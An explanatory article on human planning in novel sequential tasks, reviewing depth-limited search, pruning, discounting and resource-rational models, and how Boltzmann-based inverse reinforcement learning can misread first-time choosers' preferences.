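# How people plan in unfamiliar sequential tasks, and how reward inference misreads them

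## Sequential tasks, planning and inferring what someone wants

Economists and computer scientists both use reward inference, which means working out what a person wants from what they do. It becomes difficult when the person is doing something for the first time. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar maze looks over a complete map at the entrance, takes the left-hand corridor, picks up a small prize two steps in and goes home. A much larger prize lay at the end of the right-hand corridor. The visitor may have wanted it but failed to work out from the map that the right-hand corridor led to it. An observer who overlooks this possibility might conclude that the visitor did not care for the larger prize.

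The difference matters for predicting the visitor's next choice and for helping the visitor. If someone points out the route, a visitor who wanted the large prize will take that route next time, while one who did not want the prize will go left again.

### States, actions and long-run value

The maze is a sequential task because each action changes which situations and rewards come next. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats it as the common ground of economic and machine-learning work on inferring preferences. A state is a situation the person can be in, here a square of the maze. An action is a move open to them in that state. A transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, based only on the present state and the action. The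 reward function assigns a number to how much each outcome is worth to the person. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action the person takes there or the probability of each action.

From these parts one can compute the long-run value of an action, Q(s,a). This is the total discounted reward a person collects, on average, by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. When chance plays no part,

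Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ V(s′)

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The formula refers to itself, since V(s′) depends on the Q-values one step later, and so on to the end of the task. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

Suppose the small prize is worth 3 points and comes on the second step, the large one is worth 10 and comes on the eighth, and a gate locks behind the visitor so that they cannot change corridors. With γ = 0.9, going left has a long-run value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and going right has a value of 0.9⁷ × 10, about 4.8. Going right is the better choice unless γ drops below about 0.82. For a given γ, the maze and the reward function determine these values, whether or not the visitor can compute them.

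### Planning as search

The visitor could find out that right is better by searching a tree of possibilities in their head, which is how most cognitive theories assume people plan, as *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tree for a maze. The root is the person's present state, each branch, or edge, is an action, and each node is a state the person might reach. The leaves are the ends of the possible courses of action. A person plans by comparing how much effort the paths through the tree take and where they lead, then choosing one. A branch can represent more than a single step. In the mazes that Kryven and colleagues designed, the exit is hidden in one of several rooms, and each branch is a choice of which room to look into next.

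Such trees grow very fast. With four actions at every step, ten steps make 4¹⁰ paths, or 1,048,576. Checking one path a second without pause would take about twelve days. Twenty steps make about a trillion paths. Many of these paths double back, but even if the person can never step straight back to where they came from, ten steps still make about 79,000 paths, far too many to check at the entrance of a maze. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* notes that large tasks have too many possible sequences to consider even after excluding every loop.

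Different paths often lead to the same square, so a computer can use the Bellman equation to work out each square's value once and store it. A maze of a hundred squares then needs only a hundred values. But the number of values grows quickly when a state includes more than a location. With ten switches that open and close doors, the hundred squares become 102,400 states, because each of the 1,024 switch settings makes a different maze. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for problems with continuous variables, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

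People therefore have to manage with less than a full search. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from this limit. Economic theory had assumed a person who knew the options, could rank every outcome and could calculate the best. Simon proposed replacing that person with one who has the knowledge and computing power that people really have. This person sets an aspiration level, the least they will accept, and takes the first option that reaches it, a strategy called satisficing. For example, a house seller who has settled on $15,000 takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon also tried the idea on chess, where he estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each of the two positions he tried.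 The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

### The Boltzmann model

An observer who wants to infer rewards needs a formula for how people fall short of the best choice. The most popular one borrows its shape and its name from statistical physics:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to the exponential of β times the action's long-run value. Dividing by the sum of this expression over all available actions gives the probability itself. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and in the limit the person always chooses it. In the maze, a visitor goes right 50% of the time at β = 0, 74% at β = 0.5, 89% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3. The probabilities depend only on the differences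 between the actions' values, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

Versions of the formula differ in what goes into the exponent. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the value of acting perfectly after the present step, and divides by a parameter λ where others multiply by β. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) computes values that already allow for the person's later slips. Others score whole paths by their total reward. In all of these versions, the visitor chooses as if they had traced both corridors to the end and knew what each was worth, and then slips with some probability. None of them represents the possibility that the visitor never thought one of the corridors through.

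Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give one justification for the Boltzmann formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where they derive it as the model that assumes the least about a person who settles for good enough. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best possible by ε. With three or more options, many patterns of choice have that same average. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread pattern that still fits, because any other would add an assumption the observer has no evidence for. It is a standard result that the Boltzmann formula gives this pattern, with exactly one β for each ε. β goes to infinity as ε shrinks to zero, and is zero when ε equals the shortfall of someone choosing at random. In the maze, β = 1 matches a visitor who loses about 0.23 points on average, compared with 1.04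 for one who tosses a coin.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and the Boltzmann model are equivalent. This holds for their definition of satisficing, which concerns averages. Simon's chooser follows a procedure whose outcome depends on the order in which options come up. A visitor who would be content with 3 points and examines the left-hand corridor first goes left every time, so their choices have no spread. The entropy argument shows what an observer should assume when they know nothing about how a person chooses, but it is weaker once they know something.

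The same formula has other derivations, which give β different meanings. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises one by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in which a person starts out indifferent between the actions and puts effort into finding out which are good. There β measures how much effort they can make. In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, each person chooses perfectly according to passing tastes that the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution, the extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer in exactly the Boltzmann pattern. So a visitor who goes left one time in nine might be careless, might have little mental effort to spare, or might sometimes prefer the left-hand corridor. The formula fits all three explanations equally well, so a good fit is no evidence for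 any one of them over the others.

### From behaviour back to reward

Reward inference works backwards from people's choices to the reward function behind them. Its main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Rawat and Rust credit to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. (Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a machine to act well for a reward function that its designers supply.) Researchers infer rewards rather than simply copy what people do because rewards carry over to new situations. Knowing what each prize is worth to the visitor is still useful in a different maze, where a record of their earlier moves would be useless. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

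The logic is that of Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the observer found each reward function before seeing the behaviour. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if that reward function were the true one. Ho and colleagues write the likelihood for a whole path as the product of the probabilities of the separate actions.

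Suppose the observer of the maze initially thinks it equally likely that the large prize is worth 10 points to the visitor or only 1. The observer assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1, under which the visitor goes left with probability 0.11 if the prize is worth 10 and 0.90 if it is worth 1. After seeing one left turn, the observer therefore puts the odds at about 8 to 1 that the prize is worth only 1. The same choice on a second visit would raise the odds to 66 to 1.

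The numbers 0.11 and 0.90 came from an assumption about how the visitor plans. Chan and colleagues use "planner" to mean the rule, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a "behavioural model" and points out that every inverse reinforcement learning method needs one. Bayes' rule does not supply it. A visitor who thinks only two steps ahead would tend to go left whatever the large prize was worth, so an observer who knew about that limit would not change the odds after seeing the visitor turn left. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives a clearer example, a maze with two goals and three paths. No assignment of rewards to the goals makes all three paths optimal, but a planner that looks only a few positions ahead could take all three.

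Besides assuming a planner, the observer usually also assumes that the person's beliefs about the task are correct, so that they know where each corridor leads. Economists call this rational expectations. It is a fair approximation for a commuter on the daily route to work, but a much weaker one for someone who saw the plan of the maze a minute ago.

### What makes a task novel

A task is novel when the person has just encountered its rules or layout and has had little or no practice at it, even if parts of it are familiar. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 board games that would be new to the people playing them. All are variants of noughts and crosses in which players place pieces on empty squares. The games differ in the size and shape of the board, how many pieces a player may place in a turn, and whether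 completing a line wins or loses the game. A newcomer understands such a game after reading the rules, but has no experience of where the moves lead.

Not having computed the Q-values is different from missing information. In the mazes of Kryven and colleagues, the exit is out of sight, so even a perfect planner would have to search for it. The visitor with a map on the wall, or the newcomer with the full rules of a board game, has everything needed to compute the Q-values but has not computed them. Practice can close that gap, since a regular player knows from past games which positions tend to turn out well and can judge a move without tracing all its consequences. A first-time player has to rely on whatever search they can manage before they move. The Boltzmann model can mislead here because it assumes both players act on the same true Q-values and differ only in β.

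## Limits on how far people look ahead

Researchers often say that someone who cannot search the whole decision tree has a limited planning horizon, a phrase that covers several different behaviors. A person may stop looking ahead after a fixed number of steps, give later rewards less weight (discounting), or abandon a sequence of actions when something in it looks bad. These behaviors lead to different choices, and discounting need not be a limit on planning.

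### Depth limits, discounting and pruning

A planner with a depth limit of k works out the consequences of k steps and no more:

Qₖ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Vₖ₋₁(s′), with V₀(s) = h(s)

Qₖ(s,a) is the value of action a in state s under a k-step search, and Vₖ₋₁(s′) is the best value in the next state, s′, under a search one step shorter. When no steps remain, the planner uses h(s), an estimate of the value of everything that might follow.

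The simplest figure is zero, which means ignoring whatever lies past the last step. With h = 0 and k = 1 the planner is following a myopic strategy. A more careful planner makes a rough estimate, as a chess player does who thinks three moves ahead and then counts the pieces left on the board. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), calls a rule of this sort a heuristic function. A planner with some experience of the task can also use habit. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". For three steps of planning it gives

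Q(s,a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q_habit(s′,a′)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards the person foresees, s′ is the state they expect to reach, and Q_habit is a stored record of how well the choice a′ has paid there before. With no steps of planning the formula describes pure habit, and with enough steps it describes full planning. Someone new to a task has no such record, so they have to ignore the remainder or guess at it.

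Discounting sets γ below one in the Bellman equation, so a reward on the nth step counts for γⁿ⁻¹ of its size. This weight shrinks with each step but never reaches zero, so there is no cut-off. Discounting also saves no mental work, because the planner still has to trace every branch to the end before applying the weights. It may simply describe a preference for earlier rewards.

Pruning depends on what the planner meets along the way. In its strictest form the rule is

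Q(s,a) = r(s,a) if r(s,a) is a large loss, and r(s,a) + V(s′) otherwise

so the planner counts the loss and nothing after it. This can save a lot of effort. Three two-way choices make eight sequences, and if one of the two opening moves brings a large loss, pruning there removes nearly half the work.

### A four-step case

Suppose that going left gives rewards of 2, 0, 0, 0 over four steps, going right gives −3, 0, 0, 10, and the first move determines which series the person gets. A planner who considers all four steps compares totals of 2 and 7 and goes right. A planner who looks only three steps ahead compares 2 and −3 and goes left. A planner who considers all four steps but discounts at γ = 0.8 values going right at −3 + 0.8³ × 10 = 2.12, slightly more than 2, and goes right. A planner who prunes paths at a loss stops considering the right-hand path at −3 and goes left.

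The three-step planner and the pruner both go left, but for different reasons, and changing the −3 to 0 would distinguish them. The pruner would no longer stop there, so it would find the 10 and go right. The three-step planner would compare 2 with 0 and still go left.

The table gives the value each planner puts on going right in four versions of the task. Left is always worth 2.

| Planner | −3, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | −3, 0, 10, 0 | −3, 0, 0, 20 |
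|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 7 (right) | 10 (right) | 7 (right) | 17 (right) |
| Three steps, rest ignored | −3 (left) | 0 (left) | 7 (right) | −3 (left) |
| Discounting at 0.8 | 2.12 (right) | 5.12 (right) | 3.4 (right) | 7.24 (right) |
| Discounting at 0.7 | 0.43 (left) | 3.43 (right) | 1.9 (left) | 3.86 (right) |
| Pruning at a loss | −3 (left) | 10 (right) | −3 (left) | −3 (left) |

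Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 makes the same four choices as a full planner. With a discount factor of 0.7, they match the pruner in the first three versions and choose differently only when the final reward is larger. The three-step planner's choice changes if the final reward is moved one step closer, but not if it is made larger, because the planner doesn't search far enough ahead to reach it.

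A planner's assumptions about the steps beyond their search can matter as much as the depth of the search. If the three-step planner guesses that the position at the end of the right-hand search is worth more than 5, they go right in the original version too.

### Planning on a moving lattice

In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) measured planning depth with a lattice of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen. Participants traced a path up through its twelve rows, choosing at each step between the two disks just above. Each disk was worth 1 to 81 points depending on its area, so people could see the values without memorising them. The rows moved at 63 or 189 millimetres a second, and participants lost either 1 or 50 points for missing a disk. Only six people took part, including two researchers on the study, and all had trained the day before.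 The results therefore apply to practised people under time pressure, and first-time players may well look less far ahead.

The researchers compared each person with simulated planners that varied in planning depth, d, and in the number of touches they made before replanning, r. A planner with d = 4 and r = 2 finds the best path across the next four rows, follows it for two touches and then plans again. At the slow speed, people scored about as well as planners that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every touch, or five rows ahead and replanned only every three or four touches. At the fast speed, the matching planners looked two rows ahead and replanned at every touch, or three rows ahead and replanned only when the old plan ran out. The size of the penalty made no difference to these estimates.

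Snider and colleagues read this as a trade between looking further and replanning more often, within a fixed budget of mental work. They measured the work as the number of additions per touch for someone who adds up every path separately:

W = (d + 1) × 2ᵈ / r

Looking two rows ahead and replanning at every touch takes 12 additions, and looking five rows ahead and replanning every fourth touch takes 48. Those budgets also best fitted the fast and slow conditions, respectively. A method that keeps only the better of two paths when they meet at the same disk needs fewer additions but fitted the scores less well.

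The evidence for a depth limit is stronger than the evidence for this trade-off between depth and replanning. Among the simulated planners, deeper search raises the score and sticking to an old plan lowers it. A person's score will therefore match a series of planners, from shallow ones that replan often to deep ones that replan rarely, even if the person replanned at every touch. When the researchers looked at the paths row by row, constant replanning fit best in the middle of the lattice. People touched about one disk a second, which Snider and colleagues accept is too fast for deliberate addition. They suggest that the visual system does part of the computation.

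Response times provide some evidence, independent of people's choices, for a depth limit. People responded faster towards the end of the lattice, starting at about the point where fewer rows remained than their estimated depth, as one would expect if they had been searching a fixed number of rows and now had fewer to search.

The researchers found no sign that people simplified the search within that depth. The simulated planners matched human choices less well when they were changed to pursue only the largest disks or to avoid the smallest ones. People seemed to take almost every difference in size into account. But every disk earned points, and people could lose points only by missing one, so the lattice had no large losses to trigger the kind of pruning defined above.

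### Stopping at a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, built large losses into their task. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys, each of which always led from a given box to the same next box. They first practised until they could reach a named box in nine tries out of ten. Moves then earned or lost money. One earned 140 pence, most of the others earned or lost 20, and a few lost a large amount. In each round, volunteers started in a random box, were told how many moves they had (two to eight), and tried to earn as much as possible. The researchers treated the first 24 rounds as further training and analysed the next 24.

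The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. In the 140 group, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so pruning (not thinking past the loss) didn't reduce earnings. In the other two groups, the best route often went through the loss to the 140-pence prize, so people who pruned earned less.

The researchers fitted a series of models, using a score that penalises extra parameters. A model that searched the whole tree picked out the action people took 77% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Allowing the search to stop early improved the fit, and allowing it to stop more readily after a large loss improved it again. With q as the probability of stopping, this pruning model is

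Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − q)V(s′)

where q has one value after a large loss and another after any other move. Take a route from the 70 group that pays −70, −20, +140 and −20, a profit of 30 pence. If a person stops half the time after a large loss and a fifth of the time otherwise (figures chosen for illustration), the formula values the route at −30.4. The person sees a loss of 30 pence where there is a gain of 30, because most of the prize has dropped out of the sum.

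The estimated probability that people would stop looking ahead was higher after large losses than after other moves for 14 of 15 people in the 70 group, 12 of 16 in the 100 group and 14 of 15 in the 140 group. The tendency was no weaker in the groups where it cost money. Huys and colleagues conclude that it is a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort, though with about fifteen people in each group, the study could have missed a modest adjustment.

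Loss aversion, which means minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, can produce the same choices as pruning, but it is a preference rather than a limit on planning. A route that pays −20, −100 and +140 earns 20 overall. A person might turn it down because they never thought past the −100, or because losing 100 felt like losing 240. The researchers tested this by allowing each payoff to have its own subjective size in the model. People weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain, but the model still had to include pruning to explain their choices.

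People also made mistakes that limited planning depth cannot explain. One box was the gateway to the 140-pence move. When people reached the box before it with one move left, they could step into the gateway and lose 20 pence or go elsewhere and gain 20. They chose the gateway about 40% of the time, even though the prize was out of reach and planning one step ahead was enough to see the better move. The best model added a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before, and it matched 91% of choices. This figure measures fit, because the model's parameters were set using the same choices.

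Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, found pruning again in a similar task, along with two other ways of saving effort. People broke the task into pieces that each ended at a subgoal, and they came to reuse particular sequences of moves. A commentary by Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, works through one round with five moves. The best route collects the 140-point prize twice, but it starts with a loss of 70 and nets 70. People most often took the second-best route, which nets 60. Pruning explains this choice, because someone who stops at the first loss never discovers the best route. Planning in pieces that end at the prize also explains it, because the popular route earns more up to its first visit to the prize. The choice of route alone therefore doesn't show which of these the person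 was doing. The example also shows that people can take a shortcut in planning and lose little by it, in this case 10 points.

### Shallower planning under time pressure

Keramati and colleagues tested what people use in place of the steps they do not search. In each trial, a person chose one of two pictures, which led to one of two second-stage pairs. A choice from that pair led to one of four final pictures. Each choice led to a common result with probability 0.7 and a rare one with probability 0.3. Only one final picture held a point at any time, and the point moved to another after about five trials. Thirty students took part, half with two seconds for each response and half with 0.7 seconds.

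What a person does after winning a point depends on how far ahead they plan. Someone who plans through both stages aims for the final picture that held the point, so they consider whether each of the two transitions was common or rare. Someone who plans only one stage aims for the second-stage pair that came before the point. They repeat their first choice if a common transition led to that pair and switch if a rare one did, regardless of the second transition. Someone acting purely on habit repeats any first choice that led to a point.

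Both groups showed signs of full planning, but these were stronger in the group with more time. The sign of one-stage planning was stronger in the hurried group, but only after trials that won a point. The researchers then fitted models with every combination of full planning, plan-until-habit and pure habit. For the first choice in a trial, the best model in both groups mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and left out pure habit. Plan-until-habit had more weight in the hurried group. At the second stage, where one step of planning reaches the end, habit had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. Snider's participants also planned less deeply when they had less time, so the effect appears in two quite different tasks.

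People in this task cannot have treated the part they didn't search as worth nothing. All the points came at the final stage, so someone who planned only one stage and ignored the rest would have valued both first choices at zero and had no preference between them, but people did have a preference.

Huys and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2012, filling in the learned value of a box wherever the search stopped, and found that it explained choices no better than filling in zero. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Every move between the boxes gained or lost money, so even a short search found gains and losses to compare, and the average past value of a box was a poor guide when the number of moves left kept changing. With Keramati's pictures, a short search found no rewards. Keramati's participants also had hundreds of trials to build up habits. A first-time player has no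 such habits and has to guess when no reward is within reach.

### What choices reveal about the search

Planning can't be observed directly. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that researchers mostly infer how people search ahead by fitting a model to their choices and checking how well it predicts them. But very different searches often lead to the same move. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind over the two-step task from which Keramati's experiment was adapted. Some researchers argue that a sophisticated form of habit could produce the apparent planning in that task. Others argue that people who seem to act from habit could be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works.

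The overlap was serious even in the lattice study, where a computer altered the disks thousands of times to find layouts on which planners with different depths would take different paths. This removed only about half of the overlap. Scores differed little with depth too. Of the simulated planners that varied their depth from row to row, the worst moved at random on some rows and still earned 86.4% of the maximum, while the best earned 93.0%. The estimates of depth also depended on the method. Judged by their scores, people who replanned at every touch appeared to look four rows ahead at the slow speed and two at the fast speed. When the researchers used only the moves that fitted a single depth, the averages were 3.3 and 2.8.

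Researchers often cannot tell from the data where a person stops looking ahead, so they tend to fit a discount factor instead of a cut-off. In 2012, Huys and colleagues modelled a person who has a fixed probability, q, of stopping at each step. Averaging over every possible stopping point took too much computation, so they multiplied the value of the future by 1 − q at each step, which is the formula for discounting. They note that this formula is the exact solution to a different decision problem. Kryven and colleagues also used a discount rate to represent a limited horizon in their mazes, because it was compatible with their other models.

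The substitution can work well on the choices used for fitting and still fail on new ones. In the earlier choice between 2, 0, 0, 0 and −3, 0, 0, 10, a person who stops looking ahead with probability 0.2 after each step gets as far as the 10 on 0.8³, or 51%, of occasions. They go right on those occasions and left on the rest. A discounter with γ = 0.8 who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 0.4 also goes right 51% of the time, so this choice can't distinguish the two. If the final reward rises to 100, the discounter goes right almost every time, but the person who stops at random still goes right only 51% of the time, because a larger reward doesn't make them more likely to look far enough ahead to see it.

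A fitted discount factor also cannot represent changes of mind. Suppose a person takes one step that earns no points, then can either leave with 2 points or continue for three more steps and collect 10 on the last. At the start, a person who plans three steps ahead does not consider the 10 and intends to leave. After the first step, the 10 is within three steps, so they continue. A person with a constant discount factor would never reverse like this, because moving one step closer raises the value of both rewards in the same proportion.

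Finally, the substitution makes it unclear what would help the person. Someone who really discounts at 0.7 and a three-step planner both turn down the rewards −3, 0, 0, 10, but pointing out the final 10 changes only the three-step planner's choice.

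## Choosing how much to plan: resource-rational models

Resource-rational models try to explain why people stop thinking ahead where they do, and to predict where they will stop in an untested task. A depth limit or a pruning rule only describes where they stop. The models assume that people make the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort of thinking about it. On this view, someone who works out only three steps of a maze may be planning well if a fourth step would take real effort and would rarely change their choice.

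### Planning as a decision about thinking

The approach treats planning itself as a sequential task. In the maze, a state is a square and an action is a move. In the planning task, a state is everything the person has worked out so far, called a belief state, and an action is either to look at one more future situation or to stop looking and act. Computer scientists developed this idea to help machines decide what to compute, and *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018) applied it to people.

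Each look has a cost, λ, which stands for time and effort. Stopping pays the expected value of the best plan available:

payoff of a look = −λ

payoff of stopping = maxₚ V(b,p)

Here b is the belief state and p is a complete plan. V(b,p) adds the rewards the person has already seen along p to the average rewards they expect at the places they haven't looked. Someone who looks five times and then follows a plan worth 12 ends up with 12 − 5λ. The optimal planner chooses what to look at, and when to stop, to maximize this total on average.

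Suppose a visitor at a fork knows that the left-hand corridor is worth 3 points. The right-hand corridor holds one prize they haven't looked at, equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. Its average is 0, so without looking they go left and get 3. If they look first, they go right when the prize is 5 or 10 and left otherwise, which gives (3 + 3 + 5 + 10)/4 = 5.25 on average. Looking therefore gains them 2.25 points on average, and they should do it if the penalty for looking is smaller than that.

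| Known value of left | Average result after looking right | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A look has value only if it might change the choice. The larger the left-hand corridor's lead in points, the less likely a look is to change the choice, and once that corridor is worth 10 points, nothing on the right can beat it.

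Sometimes a look is worthwhile only because it may lead to another. Suppose left is worth 12 and the right-hand corridor holds two prizes of the same kind, one after the other. No single look can change the choice, because even if it reveals a 10, the other prize averages 0 and the expected total is still below 12. But if the first prize is a 10, a second look will reveal a total of 15 or 20 half the time. If each look deducts 0.25 points, the best policy is to look at the first prize, and to look at the second only if the first is 5 or 10. This gains half a point on average compared with going left without looking.

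A planner that judges each look as if it were the last would never start looking. Researchers in this field call such a planner "myopic", referring to how it chooses what to think about rather than how it acts. It can still look at rewards many moves away and follow a long plan, whereas someone with a myopic strategy considers only the immediate next step when choosing each action.

### Making the search visible

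Choices alone reveal little about the order in which someone thinks, so Callaway and colleagues used a task in which people have to click to see what lies ahead. They treated each click as a step of thought. The screen shows a web of places joined by arrows, and each place hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. People click on as many places as they like, then choose a route of three moves and collect the gains and losses along it.

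In the first experiment, 51 people lost one point for each click. They averaged 6.54 points a round, about 70% of the optimal planner's 9.33. In 98.6% of rounds, they took the best route given what they had revealed, so nearly all of the shortfall came from what they chose to reveal and when they stopped clicking.

The same team, with one new member, published four larger experiments in 2022. Clicks no longer took away points, but a three-second wait followed each one. In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds and could click only on places next to the start or a place they had already revealed. The team's example web has eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so the clicks carry far more information about planning than the final choice does.

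The team compared people with the optimal planner, the myopic one, a random clicker and 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model used one of three search orders:

- Breadth-first search looks at all the possible first steps, then all the second steps, and so on.
- Depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another.
- Best-first search looks further along whichever route currently promises most.

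Each of the three search orders could be combined with four rules for cutting the search short. The planner could stop when a route was good enough (satisficing), stop when the best route was far enough ahead of the next best, prune routes that fell below a threshold, or look no further than a set depth. Using any number of these rules, or none, gives 16 combinations for each order, or 48 models in total.

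On average, people earned 0.92 points less than the best possible for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. They clicked along the currently best path 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 74.6% and 100% for the optimal planner, depending on the cost of a click.

The higher the cost of each look, the more closely the planner keeps to the best path found so far. When the cost is high, a quick decision is better, and that path is the most likely to provide one. When the cost is low, only an exceptionally good path justifies stopping, and an unexplored path is more likely to turn out exceptional than one already known to be fairly good. People who clicked less did keep more closely to the best path, as the model predicts.

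People were also more likely to stop planning when the best path had a high value and when it was well ahead of the next best, as in the table above. The optimal planner gave much more weight to this lead than people did.

The team compared the models by fitting each one to some of a person's rounds and testing it on the rest. They tested on separate rounds because the heuristic models had between three and nine adjustable parameters, and a flexible model can fit old data well without predicting new data. The optimal model predicted clicks best overall and was the best model for 45 people. Some version of best-first search was best for 41 others, which is unsurprising because best-first search is close to optimal in this task.

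### Where people look first

A better test is to change the task so that a different way of searching works best. In the second experiment, 298 people chose between four separate paths of five steps each. For one group, large gains and losses could appear anywhere. For another, they could appear only on the first step of each path, and for a third, only on the last. In the third group, the final step was worth +20 with probability two-thirds and −40 with probability one-third, while every other step was worth +1 or −1.

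The optimal planner's search order resembles best-first search when large rewards can be anywhere, breadth-first search when they come early, and depth-first search when they come late. People's search order shifted in the same way. In each condition, the classical search method that made the best use of its clicks also predicted people best. When large rewards came late, people followed a path past small losses to reach its end.

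This result complicates the view that people can't plan beyond a fixed number of steps. People looked far ahead when they knew that the important rewards were there. But they had been told how rewards were distributed and had practised with immediate feedback, which the team suggests may be why they were more far-sighted than people often are in daily life. Someone new to a maze may not know where large rewards tend to be.

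The third experiment let 291 people click on any place at any time, so they could start from the end and work backwards. Many did so when the largest rewards came last. In the 2018 work, Callaway and colleagues had found the same shift in a similar task. When the largest rewards came last, 95.0% of first clicks went to a possible end point, compared with 0.3% when they came first.

People nevertheless favoured forward search. When large rewards could be anywhere, they clicked 92.4% of the time on a place whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. Under that model, looking at a first step was as good as looking at a second step, but people strongly preferred to look at a first step. This habit reduced their performance only slightly, because a planner that searches only forwards does nearly as well as the optimal model in this condition.

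In the fourth experiment, 93 people acted as travel agents who had to find a cheap route across an island with eleven cities. A night in each city cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and people had to type a city's name to see its price. Only 7.2% of their searches skipped ahead to a city with no revealed predecessor, though they skipped ahead more often when it was more useful. The optimal model predicted their searches best, but only after the team added a preference for forward search. Without that preference, it predicted them less well than breadth-first search did.

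The four experiments covered eight environments, and the optimal model predicted people better than any of the heuristic combinations in seven of them. The exception was the condition in the second experiment in which large rewards could be anywhere. The heuristic models came closer when the team gave them better stopping rules, which took account of the whole range of possible rewards, and they then predicted people better than the optimal model in two of the eight environments. The myopic model generally did badly at earning points and at predicting people, so it probably doesn't explain how people get close to the optimum. The team doesn't explain the mental steps people take.

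### Planning as far as the problem requires

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) used a task in which nothing was hidden. People saw a grid on their phones and had to trace a path with a finger, collecting every gem without passing through the same point twice. They could back up and try again, but they had 60 seconds and earned more for finishing sooner. There were 90 different grids, and the analysis covers the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 of them. Those 65 were probably more persistent than most people, and perhaps more skilled.

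Here planning depth means the number of gems someone plans to collect before moving. A planner of depth 1 takes the shortest path to a single gem, then plans again. A planner of depth 3 finds the shortest path through three gems. Depth 1 is enough on some grids, but on others going to the nearest gem leads to a dead end. The researchers labelled each grid with the smallest depth, from 1 to 8, at which a planner could solve it. They then ran each planner 500 times per grid and compared the number of gems it collected with the number people collected before they first backed up.

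In each of the eight groups of grids, the planner that most often matched people best searched only to the minimum depth required. A model that adjusted its depth to each grid also described people better than any fixed-depth model did. People didn't know the required depth beforehand. The researchers suggest that people might have judged it from a first impression of the grid, or searched a little way and then gone deeper until they found a solution. The second method doesn't require calculating costs and benefits.

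The evidence that people adapt their planning depth is weaker once the models are allowed to make random moves. Random moves improved the fit to people's behaviour, but the model that adapts its depth then did no better than one with a fixed depth of 8, which plans the whole route before moving because no grid had more than eight gems. People might have looked only as far as each grid required, or they might have tried to plan the whole route and made more mistakes on harder grids. Consistent with the second explanation, the rate of random moves needed to fit their behaviour rose with the required depth (correlation 0.6).

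Models with occasional random moves fitted people's behavior better on every grid than models with a softmax rule, which uses the same exponential form as the Boltzmann formula.

Unlike all of these planners, people also didn't take the shortest paths between gems. They preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when this meant a detour. The researchers interpreted this preference as a way to keep options open. It could also help people avoid dead ends without planning far ahead, so their success on a difficult grid doesn't by itself prove that they planned deeply.

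### Looking far or looking widely

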